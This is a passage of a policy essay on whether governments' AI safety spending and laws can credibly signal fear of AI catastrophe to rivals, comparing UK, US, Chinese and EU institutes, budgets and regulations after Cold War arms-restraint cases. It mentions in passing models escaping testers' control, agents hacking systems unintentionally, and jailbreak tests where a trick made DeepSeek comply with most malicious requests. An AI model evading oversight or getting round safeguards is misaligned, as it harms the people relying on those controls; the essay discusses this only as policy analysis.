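Because the promises were not written into a treaty, they did not legally bar new deployments. Russia said in 2023 that it had begun moving tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus. The same year, Congress ordered work on a new nuclear cruise missile for American submarines.

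### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. On 18 April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of this kind. The United States was the first country to make this commitment.

The United States gave up very little when it pledged in 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. It had already shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite, and the pledge let it keep its missiles, rehearse without hitting anything and develop other anti-satellite weapons. It also operated more satellites than the rest of the world combined, so it had the most to lose from debris. A government that wanted to dominate space would have willingly made the same pledge.

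Many governments welcomed it anyway. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had done so. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India, which had destroyed a satellite in 2019, abstained. Chinese and Russian diplomats objected that the pledge did not restrict existing weapons and favoured a country that had already finished its tests. Russia and China preferred their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which the United States opposed because it lacked verification and didn't cover ground-launched missiles.

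Russia and China could count American satellites, so they didn't need a costly signal to believe that the United States disliked space debris. They objected to a rule that would preserve an American advantage.

At the start of 2026, neither Russia nor China had made the pledge, and no country was publicly known to have conducted another destructive test. The absence of tests is weak evidence that the pledge worked. China, India and Russia had each destroyed one satellite between 2007 and 2021, and at that rate of three in 15 years, there was about a 45% chance of four years without a test anyway. American officials also said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which the pledge doesn't cover.

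### Comparing the cases

| Measure | Cost to the government | Reversibility | What outsiders could observe | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Low, given its nuclear arsenal | Slow, because it destroyed the stocks | Disposal of stocks, but not all later research | The Soviet Union signed a ban and secretly expanded its programme |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | High, especially in the ability to attack by surprise | Difficult after the revolutions of 1989 | Most troop and tank movements | Suspicion, then an American offer within six months and a treaty in 1990 |
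| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Low for the US, probably higher for the Soviet Union | Quick for stored warheads, slow for destroyed ones | Some withdrawals, but not the destruction of warheads | Gorbachev answered in eight days |
| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Very low | Immediate | Any destructive test | 36 other countries joined, but not Russia or China |

Gorbachev's troop cuts, the largest sacrifice in the table, did the most to change a rival's estimates. But four cases can't establish a rule, and these four are a selected sample, because restraint that changed nothing is easier to forget. Historians keep returning to Nixon's decision because of the Soviet deception that followed, and to Gorbachev's cuts because the Cold War ended soon afterwards.

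Under Khrushchev, the Soviet Union unilaterally cut its forces by more than two million between 1955 and 1958, over four times as many as Gorbachev later promised to cut. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested in 1956 that he would rather have the demobilized men in uniform than making atomic bombs. Khrushchev announced a further cut of 1.2 million in January 1960, but suspended it the following year during the Berlin crisis.

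## The spending record: what AI safety institutes cost their governments

The most common step governments have taken over AI risk, since 2023, is to fund institutes that test advanced models and study how they could cause serious harm. Unlike Gorbachev's cuts, which took tanks away from the Soviet army, this step takes nothing away from an AI programme. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at a summit at Bletchley Park, and by February 2025 ten jurisdictions had one, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

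A foreign government can usually look up what an institute costs, but it is much harder to show that a government with no fear of AI would have refused to pay for one.

### The budgets and some comparisons

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls itself "the world's largest and best-funded team" of its kind in a job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. It started with about £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff. The British science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) planned to spend £60 million on the institute's research and development in 2026–27, £9 million (13%) less than the year before.

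On 24 October the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread the money over three years, the institute would have about £100 million a year.

The American counterpart is CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its budget at $11 million and said the administration had asked Congress for $28 million for 2027. The Associated Press put it at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

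The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025. One of its units works on AI safety, while others promote AI research and industry. That year the office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing dangers such as loss of control.

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had a budget or staff of its own.

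The table compares these sums with money that the same governments have set aside for AI capability. The last column shows how long Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would together take to spend as much as each institute. After the companies' first-quarter results, the Financial Times put their planned capital spending for 2026 at about $725 billion, or roughly $83 million an hour.

| Body | Its budget | Capability spending by the same government | Ratio | Equivalent company spending |
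|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million for 2026–27 | £290 million for large-scale computing and the Sovereign AI programme, 2026–27 | 5 to 1 | 1 hour |
| US CAISI | $11 million for 2026 | $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026 | 1,200 to 1 | 8 minutes |
| EU AI Office safety contracts | €9 million over several years | €20 billion planned fund for very large AI data centres | 2,200 to 1 | 8 minutes |
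| China's CnAISDA | No separate budget apparent | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) state-backed AI fund | — | — |

The ratios are rough because the capability figures cover different things. British scientists also use public supercomputers for work other than AI, most of the Pentagon's money was for drones and other vehicles, and the Commission hoped that investors would supply part of the European fund. Even so, no reasonable choice of figures would make the American or European safety budget look large. The four companies plan to spend about 8,900 times the British institute's budget and 66,000 times CAISI's.

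Published budgets may also leave out some safety work. Republican senator Budd (2026) noted that an executive order of 2 June also gave instructions to the National Security Agency and other security bodies. If intelligence agencies test AI models, much of the cost is probably secret. Secret spending might make a country safer, but it can't reassure a rival that doesn't know about it.

### Why a government without the fear would pay

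The Trump administration has resisted curbs on AI and talks about winning, yet it asked Congress to increase CAISI's budget by more than 150%. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by Trump allies, argued in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that CAISI lacked appropriate funding. OpenAI also wanted more money for CAISI.

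CAISI's low cost is part of the explanation. IFP estimated that the government could close CAISI's funding gap for the price of one F-35A fighter jet. The budget that would give CAISI the increase cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14% overall, so the administration did put CAISI ahead of other science. But the same budget also protected AI development, which the administration didn't rank below CAISI.

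Safety research can also make AI more useful and easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of its GPT-3 model on people's ratings of their answers, a method that researchers had developed partly to make AI follow human intentions. People preferred the answers of a retrained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers were sceptical of technical cooperation with China on AI safety, partly because it might accidentally improve China's AI capabilities.

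Testing is also attractive because governments can use it to learn what their own companies' models and their rivals' can do. CAISI evaluates the most advanced American and foreign models, according to the House Science Committee (2026), and its plans for the $28 million include "analyzing frontier PRC models". In tests CAISI published in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance. CAISI later estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind, which would interest any government trying to win an AI race.

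These tests may well have made people safer, since a company choosing a model should know how easily attackers can misuse it. But they also gave the United States intelligence about a competitor and gave customers a reason to buy American.

An institute can also influence the standards that companies and other countries adopt. The Commerce Department told CAISI to help companies write voluntary standards and to resist what it considered excessive foreign regulation, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Gates and Szakal list the "global adoption of American AI" among the purposes of the extra money. China has a similar interest, and at its launch CnAISDA called for closer international cooperation on safety standards, which would give Chinese experts a say in writing them.

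In the worked example, a payment could separate the two types of state if the fearful one valued being believed more than the other did. But $11 million is too little to separate them if the intelligence it buys about Chinese models is worth $11 million by itself.

Britain's spending has a different weakness as a signal. British companies aren't close to leading the race on their own, and the institute mainly tests models from American companies, so Britain can pay for a lot of testing without slowing any programme it hopes will win. The United States, which has the most AI development to lose, spends about an eighth as much.

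Britain's extra £120 million looks like a response to evidence, because it followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The same package included £130 million for cyber defence and £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. But it also aimed to "scale up home grown AI firms", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The government seems worried about what AI could do to Britain, but it also wants British companies to build more of it.

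### The two institutes that dropped "safety"

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and wouldn't deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to study loss of control over AI. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the job it advertised in August 2026 was in a team working on autonomous systems.

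The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with companies. Its new tasks included looking for hidden backdoors in foreign AI and studying how widely people had adopted it. Singer and colleagues noted that CAISI kept many of the institute's functions.

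A Chinese analyst shouldn't infer much from the names alone. A frightened government might replace "safety" with "security" because "security" wins more votes in parliament, and a government that cared only about competition could easily have kept the old name. The new American mandate is more informative. Biden's officials had described the institute as a way to reduce the risks of AI, including American AI. Lutnick described it as a way to help American companies and find threats in foreign models, which fits a government that mainly fears its rival's AI.

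CAISI's troubles in 2026 would worry an observer more than its name, and none of them required repealing a law. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. He wanted publication to resume partly because of CAISI's role in finding risks in Chinese models, according to his office. In November, CAISI still had no permanent head and wasn't publishing.

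A more favourable explanation is that the government has become more frightened of AI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where an official said poor coordination had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to AI decisions. A more frightened government might do this, and might also keep alarming results secret. But so might a government that wanted to protect its companies from bad publicity. The silence makes it harder for Beijing to tell which motive explains it.

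In June, a House committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If passed, the bill would make it harder for a president to close the centre, although Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

### China's network

CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of an AI summit in Paris. Britain and the United States built new government organisations, but China joined existing institutions into a network. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies connected to the industry ministry. The telephone number and address on its website belonged to Tsinghua, and the website appeared to exist only in English. Its founders said they had the government's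 support, but Singer and colleagues couldn't establish which part of the government supported them.

They concluded that the network's main job was to represent China abroad, and that the leadership had probably backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions. The names suggest something similar, since "safety" comes before "development" in the English name but after it in the Chinese one. CnAISDA itself doesn't test models, though some of its members do, and it puts no binding requirements on Chinese companies.

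The case that it reflects real concern rests largely on the people involved. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a government-supported conference in Shanghai in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. He was speaking at home, so he wasn't just telling foreigners what they wanted to hear. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders also set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. The official summary of an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for monitoring and emergency response.

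Both accounts can be right, because Yao can be frightened while the officials who approved his network want a say in international discussions. But the network is mainly evidence of what Yao and his colleagues fear. It cost the state almost nothing, and a government that considered AI safe would still have wanted someone to send to Paris. The missing budget doesn't show that the leadership is unafraid, either. Several of the network's members were already testing models for dangers such as advice on making chemical weapons, and their spending wouldn't appear in CnAISDA's accounts.

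A Chinese budget for domestic testing would be better evidence than the network. The evidence would be stronger still if the testers could slow down a company such as DeepSeek, whose founder met Xi soon after its success in January 2025.

### Spending that would tell a rival more

An ambitious state could give up a testing budget more easily than computing power its developers want, knowledge its rival lacks, or the release of its best models.

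Safety testers would benefit from the computing power. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Requiring the four American companies to devote 1% of their planned capital spending to safety testing would direct about $7 billion to it, or almost 90 years of the British institute's present budget. An ambitious government would be more reluctant to require that, because its companies would have fewer chips for building better models. The signal would be weaker if the tests also improved the companies' products.

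Britain has done a small version of this. In 2023 it promised its institute priority access to the country's public AI computers, and it has since opened a large one, Isambard-AI, in Bristol. Nobody was going to use these computers to train a model that rivaled the best American ones, so it was mostly academic researchers who gave up computing time. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to provide up to £200 million of credits for using their models in Britain's biosecurity work. That is more than three times the institute's annual budget, but the companies set the price of the credits, and supplying them probably costs much less.

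A promise of computing power is also hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. A government could break such a promise just as quietly unless outsiders could see how it allocated computing power in its data centres.

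Sharing results with a rival would require less money but more trust. Britain already publishes some of its findings, including a report on trends across more than 30 models it has tested, so officials in Beijing can read them. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to look for weaknesses in AI systems. But neither country is competing with China for the lead, and the United States has made cooperation harder by placing the Beijing academy on a trade blacklist.

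CAISI's published tests of DeepSeek gave China some information about the flaws in its own models. Washington would send a much stronger signal by telling Beijing about an American model that had escaped its testers' control, and explaining how. An ambitious state would worry that such a report would embarrass its companies or help its rival, but a fearful one might accept those risks to help the rival avoid the same accident. The two governments could use the incident channel they announced in September for this. But the tester would have to leave out details that would help the other side build a dangerous system, and leaving out too much might make the report unconvincing.

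The nearest case to a government blocking the release of a leading domestic model came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including foreign employees of the company, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Officials had earlier tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order*. The order came less than two weeks after Anthropic filed to go public, following an investment round that valued it at nearly $1 trillion.

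That was a burden on an American leader in AI, and no safety institute's budget comes close to it. But an export control is an odd way to show fear of one's own AI. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which suggests officials worried about other people misusing the model. An official told Axios that the block might last a few weeks, until the government's own security was stronger. The order didn't require Anthropic to stop training new models. The administration also had other quarrels with the company, which had refused to give the Pentagon full control over its AI.

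American customers lost the models only because Anthropic had no immediate way to exclude only foreigners. To Beijing, the order would have looked much like existing restrictions on selling chips to China. Washington would have given better evidence that it feared losing control of AI if it had withdrawn a model from Americans because CAISI found that the model was escaping control.

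## The legal record: rules that governments impose on their own AI companies

A law can burden AI companies every day for years, which no testing institute does. Its text is also public, so a rival government can read it. But most of the rules now in force in China, the United States and Europe address problems other than catastrophe.

Five questions help an observer judge what a rule reveals about a government's fear:

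- Does it address catastrophe or something else?
- Does it bind the companies that lead the country's AI development?
- What does it cost a company to comply with the rule, or to break it?
- Has the government enforced it against a leading domestic company?
- How easily could the government repeal it?

How strongly a domestic AI law signals a government's fear of catastrophe depends on how much the government expects to lose by passing it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that clear rules can help AI companies by reducing uncertainty, and that governments are wrong to think they must drop safety rules to win the AI race. A government that agreed would expect to lose little by regulating, so its laws would be weak evidence that it fears catastrophe. But if a government regulated despite believing that this would give its rival the lead, the signal would be strong, even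 if Abiri is right and the government had overestimated the loss.

### China's controls on generative AI

Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, China requires a company to register a generative AI service and assess its security before release if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A technical standard published in 2024 describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers sampled must be acceptable.

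Those 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and invasions of privacy, but not a model escaping human control. The standard's introduction urges companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but the standard sets no tests for these abilities. The measures also exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a company can train a very dangerous model without registering it.

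The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, acknowledged this emphasis in November 2025. It reported that Chinese tests focus on domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on the dangers of advanced models. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the academy gave loss of control a "medium-low priority" because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term. An ambitious state might describe the risk in much the same way, although the academy also wanted long-term monitoring.

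Political controls can still be a heavy burden on AI companies. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after regulators had approved it. Five months is a long delay in AI, but the government's worry about dissent explains it, even if the government has no fear of catastrophe. Registration has since become more routine, and companies had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

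China's newer rules deal with other harms. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, partly to prevent fraud and rumours. Rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours and to bring in a human if a user talked about suicide. ByteDance and Alibaba decided to disable customised human-like agents before the deadline, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). China's largest technology companies evidently take the rules on human-like AI seriously, but those rules are meant to protect lonely users and children and don't address risks to humanity as a whole.

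China's government is also concerned about job losses from AI. An 18-point plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, encourages companies to warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale and to help them retrain (Rai, 2026, *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*). The plan might slow the use of AI in factories and offices without slowing the development of stronger models.

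Amendments to China's national Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI. It promises state support for AI research and computing infrastructure and calls for better risk assessment and supervision. The amendments also raised the highest fines to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million. These fines apply to especially serious breaches of network security or content rules and aren't specific to AI.

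### How Beijing treated its platform companies

Beijing seriously hurt its own technology companies between 2020 and 2022. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market debut of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. The following April they fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its domestic sales in 2019. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after it listed in New York, and a year later they fined it 8 billion yuan. Investors responded by selling, and Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

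The government acted because it was worried about monopolies, financial risk, data security and the influence of rich businessmen, not because it feared AI. But the episode shows how quickly it can act on its fears. If Xi concluded that DeepSeek's next model might escape control, he could probably stop the company within days, and nobody could realistically challenge him in court.

The lack of any comparable action against AI developers is therefore only weak evidence that Xi doesn't yet think the danger is close, because shopping and taxi apps were never going to decide a contest with the United States. Beijing kept promoting chips and AI while it punished the platforms, so an American official could conclude that it is harsh only with companies it can spare. A frightened Chinese leadership might also hesitate to stop DeepSeek while American companies kept going.

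The crackdown was also easy to end, because the government had started it without a new statute and so had none to repeal. By April 2022, with the economy slowing, the Politburo was promising to support platform companies again.

Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who has written a book about the crackdown, thinks Beijing has deliberately gone easier on AI. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she calls its approach "strategically lenient". She argues that the rules give the public little protection and mainly assure companies, investors and local officials that the state wants the industry to grow. This leniency may give Chinese developers a short-term advantage over foreign ones, but regulators could respond too late to prevent a serious accident.

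The history of the 2023 measures supports her. The first draft, in April, covered research as well as public services and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan. By July regulators had exempted research and removed those fines, although they could still suspend a service. Draft data rules from November 2026 follow the same pattern. They would forbid AI companies to generate content that endangers national security or departs from "mainstream values". But a company that had taken reasonable precautions could cite those precautions to reduce or escape its liability, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026).

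Zhang's argument leaves open whether China's leaders are afraid, because a fearful government that was trailing its rival might also regulate gently. But if the rules are lenient by design, Beijing can't point to them as a sacrifice.

### The AI law China hasn't passed

A general AI law could address catastrophe directly. China's State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer, and by late 2025 the law no longer looked urgent. But Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and safety standards for every stage of a system's life.

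SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* interpreted the announcement as a response to worldwide worry about losing control of AI. Wang did say that developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised companies transition periods to lighten their burden, and regulatory sandboxes where they can experiment under looser rules, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026). Wang works in the innovation and high technology department of the commission, which is China's economic planning agency. A law from that department will probably try to help the industry as well as restrain it.

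China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also called in September for a comprehensive system to control AI risks to be set up soon, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His ministry's job is to protect the Communist Party's rule, so his idea of AI risk includes many things that would not worry a safety researcher in California.

The most relevant proposal comes from Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. AI Safety in China reports that he wants to let the State Council, under strict conditions, suspend the development or use of AI that could threaten human survival. This would be the first Chinese rule aimed directly at the fear that Xi professes. But Beijing has already shown that it can stop a company whenever it likes, so it would give up almost nothing by writing this power into law. A law that required the State Council to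 suspend a project after a specified warning sign would be more convincing, because a government that only wanted to win would dislike committing to that decision in advance.

In early November China's legislature was reviewing a decision to ratify the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026). China had still not passed a general AI law in December. At a forum in Hong Kong that month, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported. If China made that exception binding, it would give Washington stronger evidence that China fears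 AI catastrophe than all its rules on labels and chatbots do.

### State laws in America

American states have gone further than China in legislating about AI catastrophe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The dangers it lists include models helping with weapons of mass destruction and evading their developers' control.

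SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

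California's AI safety law, SB 53, doesn't limit what a company may build. A developer can write a modest safety plan, follow it and still train the most powerful model in the world. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own plan required. OpenAI denied the accusation. Even if the group was right, OpenAI could have complied by writing a plan that didn't require those safeguards.

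California considered a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and made them liable for some disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after much of the industry objected.

New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. The Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois lawmakers took up the same subject in SB 315. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to bring back a bill requiring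 safety plans and incident reports.

A Chinese official could find SB 53 somewhat reassuring. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so the state law covers much of the national industry. Anyone in Beijing can also read the companies' safety plans, and incident reports to California could supply some of the information that Triolo thinks the US–China incident channel would need.

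SB 53 shows what California's legislators fear, but they don't direct the Pentagon, negotiate with China or decide whether the United States will race to build advanced AI. The federal government's reaction to the law is better evidence of its own views.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Trump tried to get rid of state AI laws. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law declaring that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks said that 50 sets of rules might "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race".

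This is better evidence about the national government than SB 53 is. An administration afraid of its own country's AI would have had reason to welcome a law that only required companies to write safety plans and report accidents. Such an administration might still have preferred one strong national rule to many state ones, but the actual administration wasn't offering one at the time. The March proposal covered children, electricity prices, copyright and censorship.

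Trump hasn't yet succeeded in overriding state AI laws. The Senate had already rejected a broad federal override by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). By May the Justice Department had set up its task force, but work on other important parts of the order had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Colorado did replace its AI Act with a weaker law that month, while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where they conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

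In the spring, the administration came closer to restraining companies. After Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, officials considered requiring government clearance before companies released some advanced models. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to approving new medicines. An early draft of the resulting order gave agencies 90 days of access to a model before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June shortened this to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and companies can decline to give access.

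Trump had revoked Biden's order the year before, and Democratic senator Mark Warner said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", Newsday reported. The retreat from clearance to voluntary access shows roughly how far the administration was willing to restrain its own companies. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, links cybersecurity to "our global AI dominance" in its statement of policy.

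Beijing can't learn much from the testing itself. In September a coalition of advocacy groups complained that the framework for reviewing models was confidential and asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If officials have quietly talked a company out of a dangerous release, they get no credit for it abroad.

Congress may produce a stronger law. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would require independent audits of the largest developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also stop states from regulating how companies build AI. Both provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fiefia objected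 to overriding state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". An expiry date also weakens the law as a signal, since the government can let it lapse without voting to repeal it.

The two representatives then sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was rewriting in November. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This kind of development is close to the process that most worries people who fear losing control of AI. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

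Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill and everyone voted, they would need at least 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. A law passed that way would restrain American companies and might reassure Beijing, but Beijing would also see that the president had fought it. Trump's signature would be better evidence of his fear, particularly if he signed despite complaints from his party's donors.

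### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's main answer to the AI incidents of 2026 was a one-page agreement. On 29 September leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed themselves to:

- monitoring what their models can do and whether they follow human intentions, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
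- having an internal team check that the controls work
- hiring an independent auditor or evaluator
- giving an independent committee of the board responsibility for the results.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that the companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems unintentionally. This addresses one part of the risk of losing control of AI, and comes two months after OpenAI discovered what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

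Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and method. A company that lied to the public about hiring an auditor might break consumer protection law, but one that ignored its auditor's findings would mostly risk embarrassment. Microsoft and Amazon, whose leaders attended the meeting, didn't sign.

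The accord would suit an ambitious government. Auditors cost these companies a trivial share of their revenue, and nothing in the text makes a company slow down. Companies can use the accord to argue against stricter laws, and Sacks praised them for "accepting responsibility" as though that were enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called it only "a start". The text does allow for its measures to become law.

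In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vice-President JD Vance and Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). On 3 December officials from the task force and the companies agreed that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then too, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

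These deadlines make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can ask in January who the auditors are. But the president can dismiss all of its supervisors and has promised not to "stifle" the technology. Beijing would learn more from what happens when an auditor first finds a serious problem. If the task force then pressed the company to hold back a valuable model and the company did, that would be a sacrifice, and the accord would have achieved more than SB 53 despite having no legal force.

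### What Europe gives up

The European Union has the broadest binding rules on advanced models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI. The heaviest duties apply to models that may pose "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs in this group. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice that companies can use to comply lists loss of control among the risks they must assess.

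Enforcement began a year later, in August 2026. The European Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Such an order could hurt a leading developer more than any fine, but it would apply only in Europe, and the developer could keep training models elsewhere.

These rules address catastrophe and carry a serious penalty, but the most advanced developers they bind are foreign. If compliance delays an OpenAI model by a month, European customers wait a month and an American company loses sales, but Europe had no lead to lose. As a signal, Britain's institute has the same weakness.

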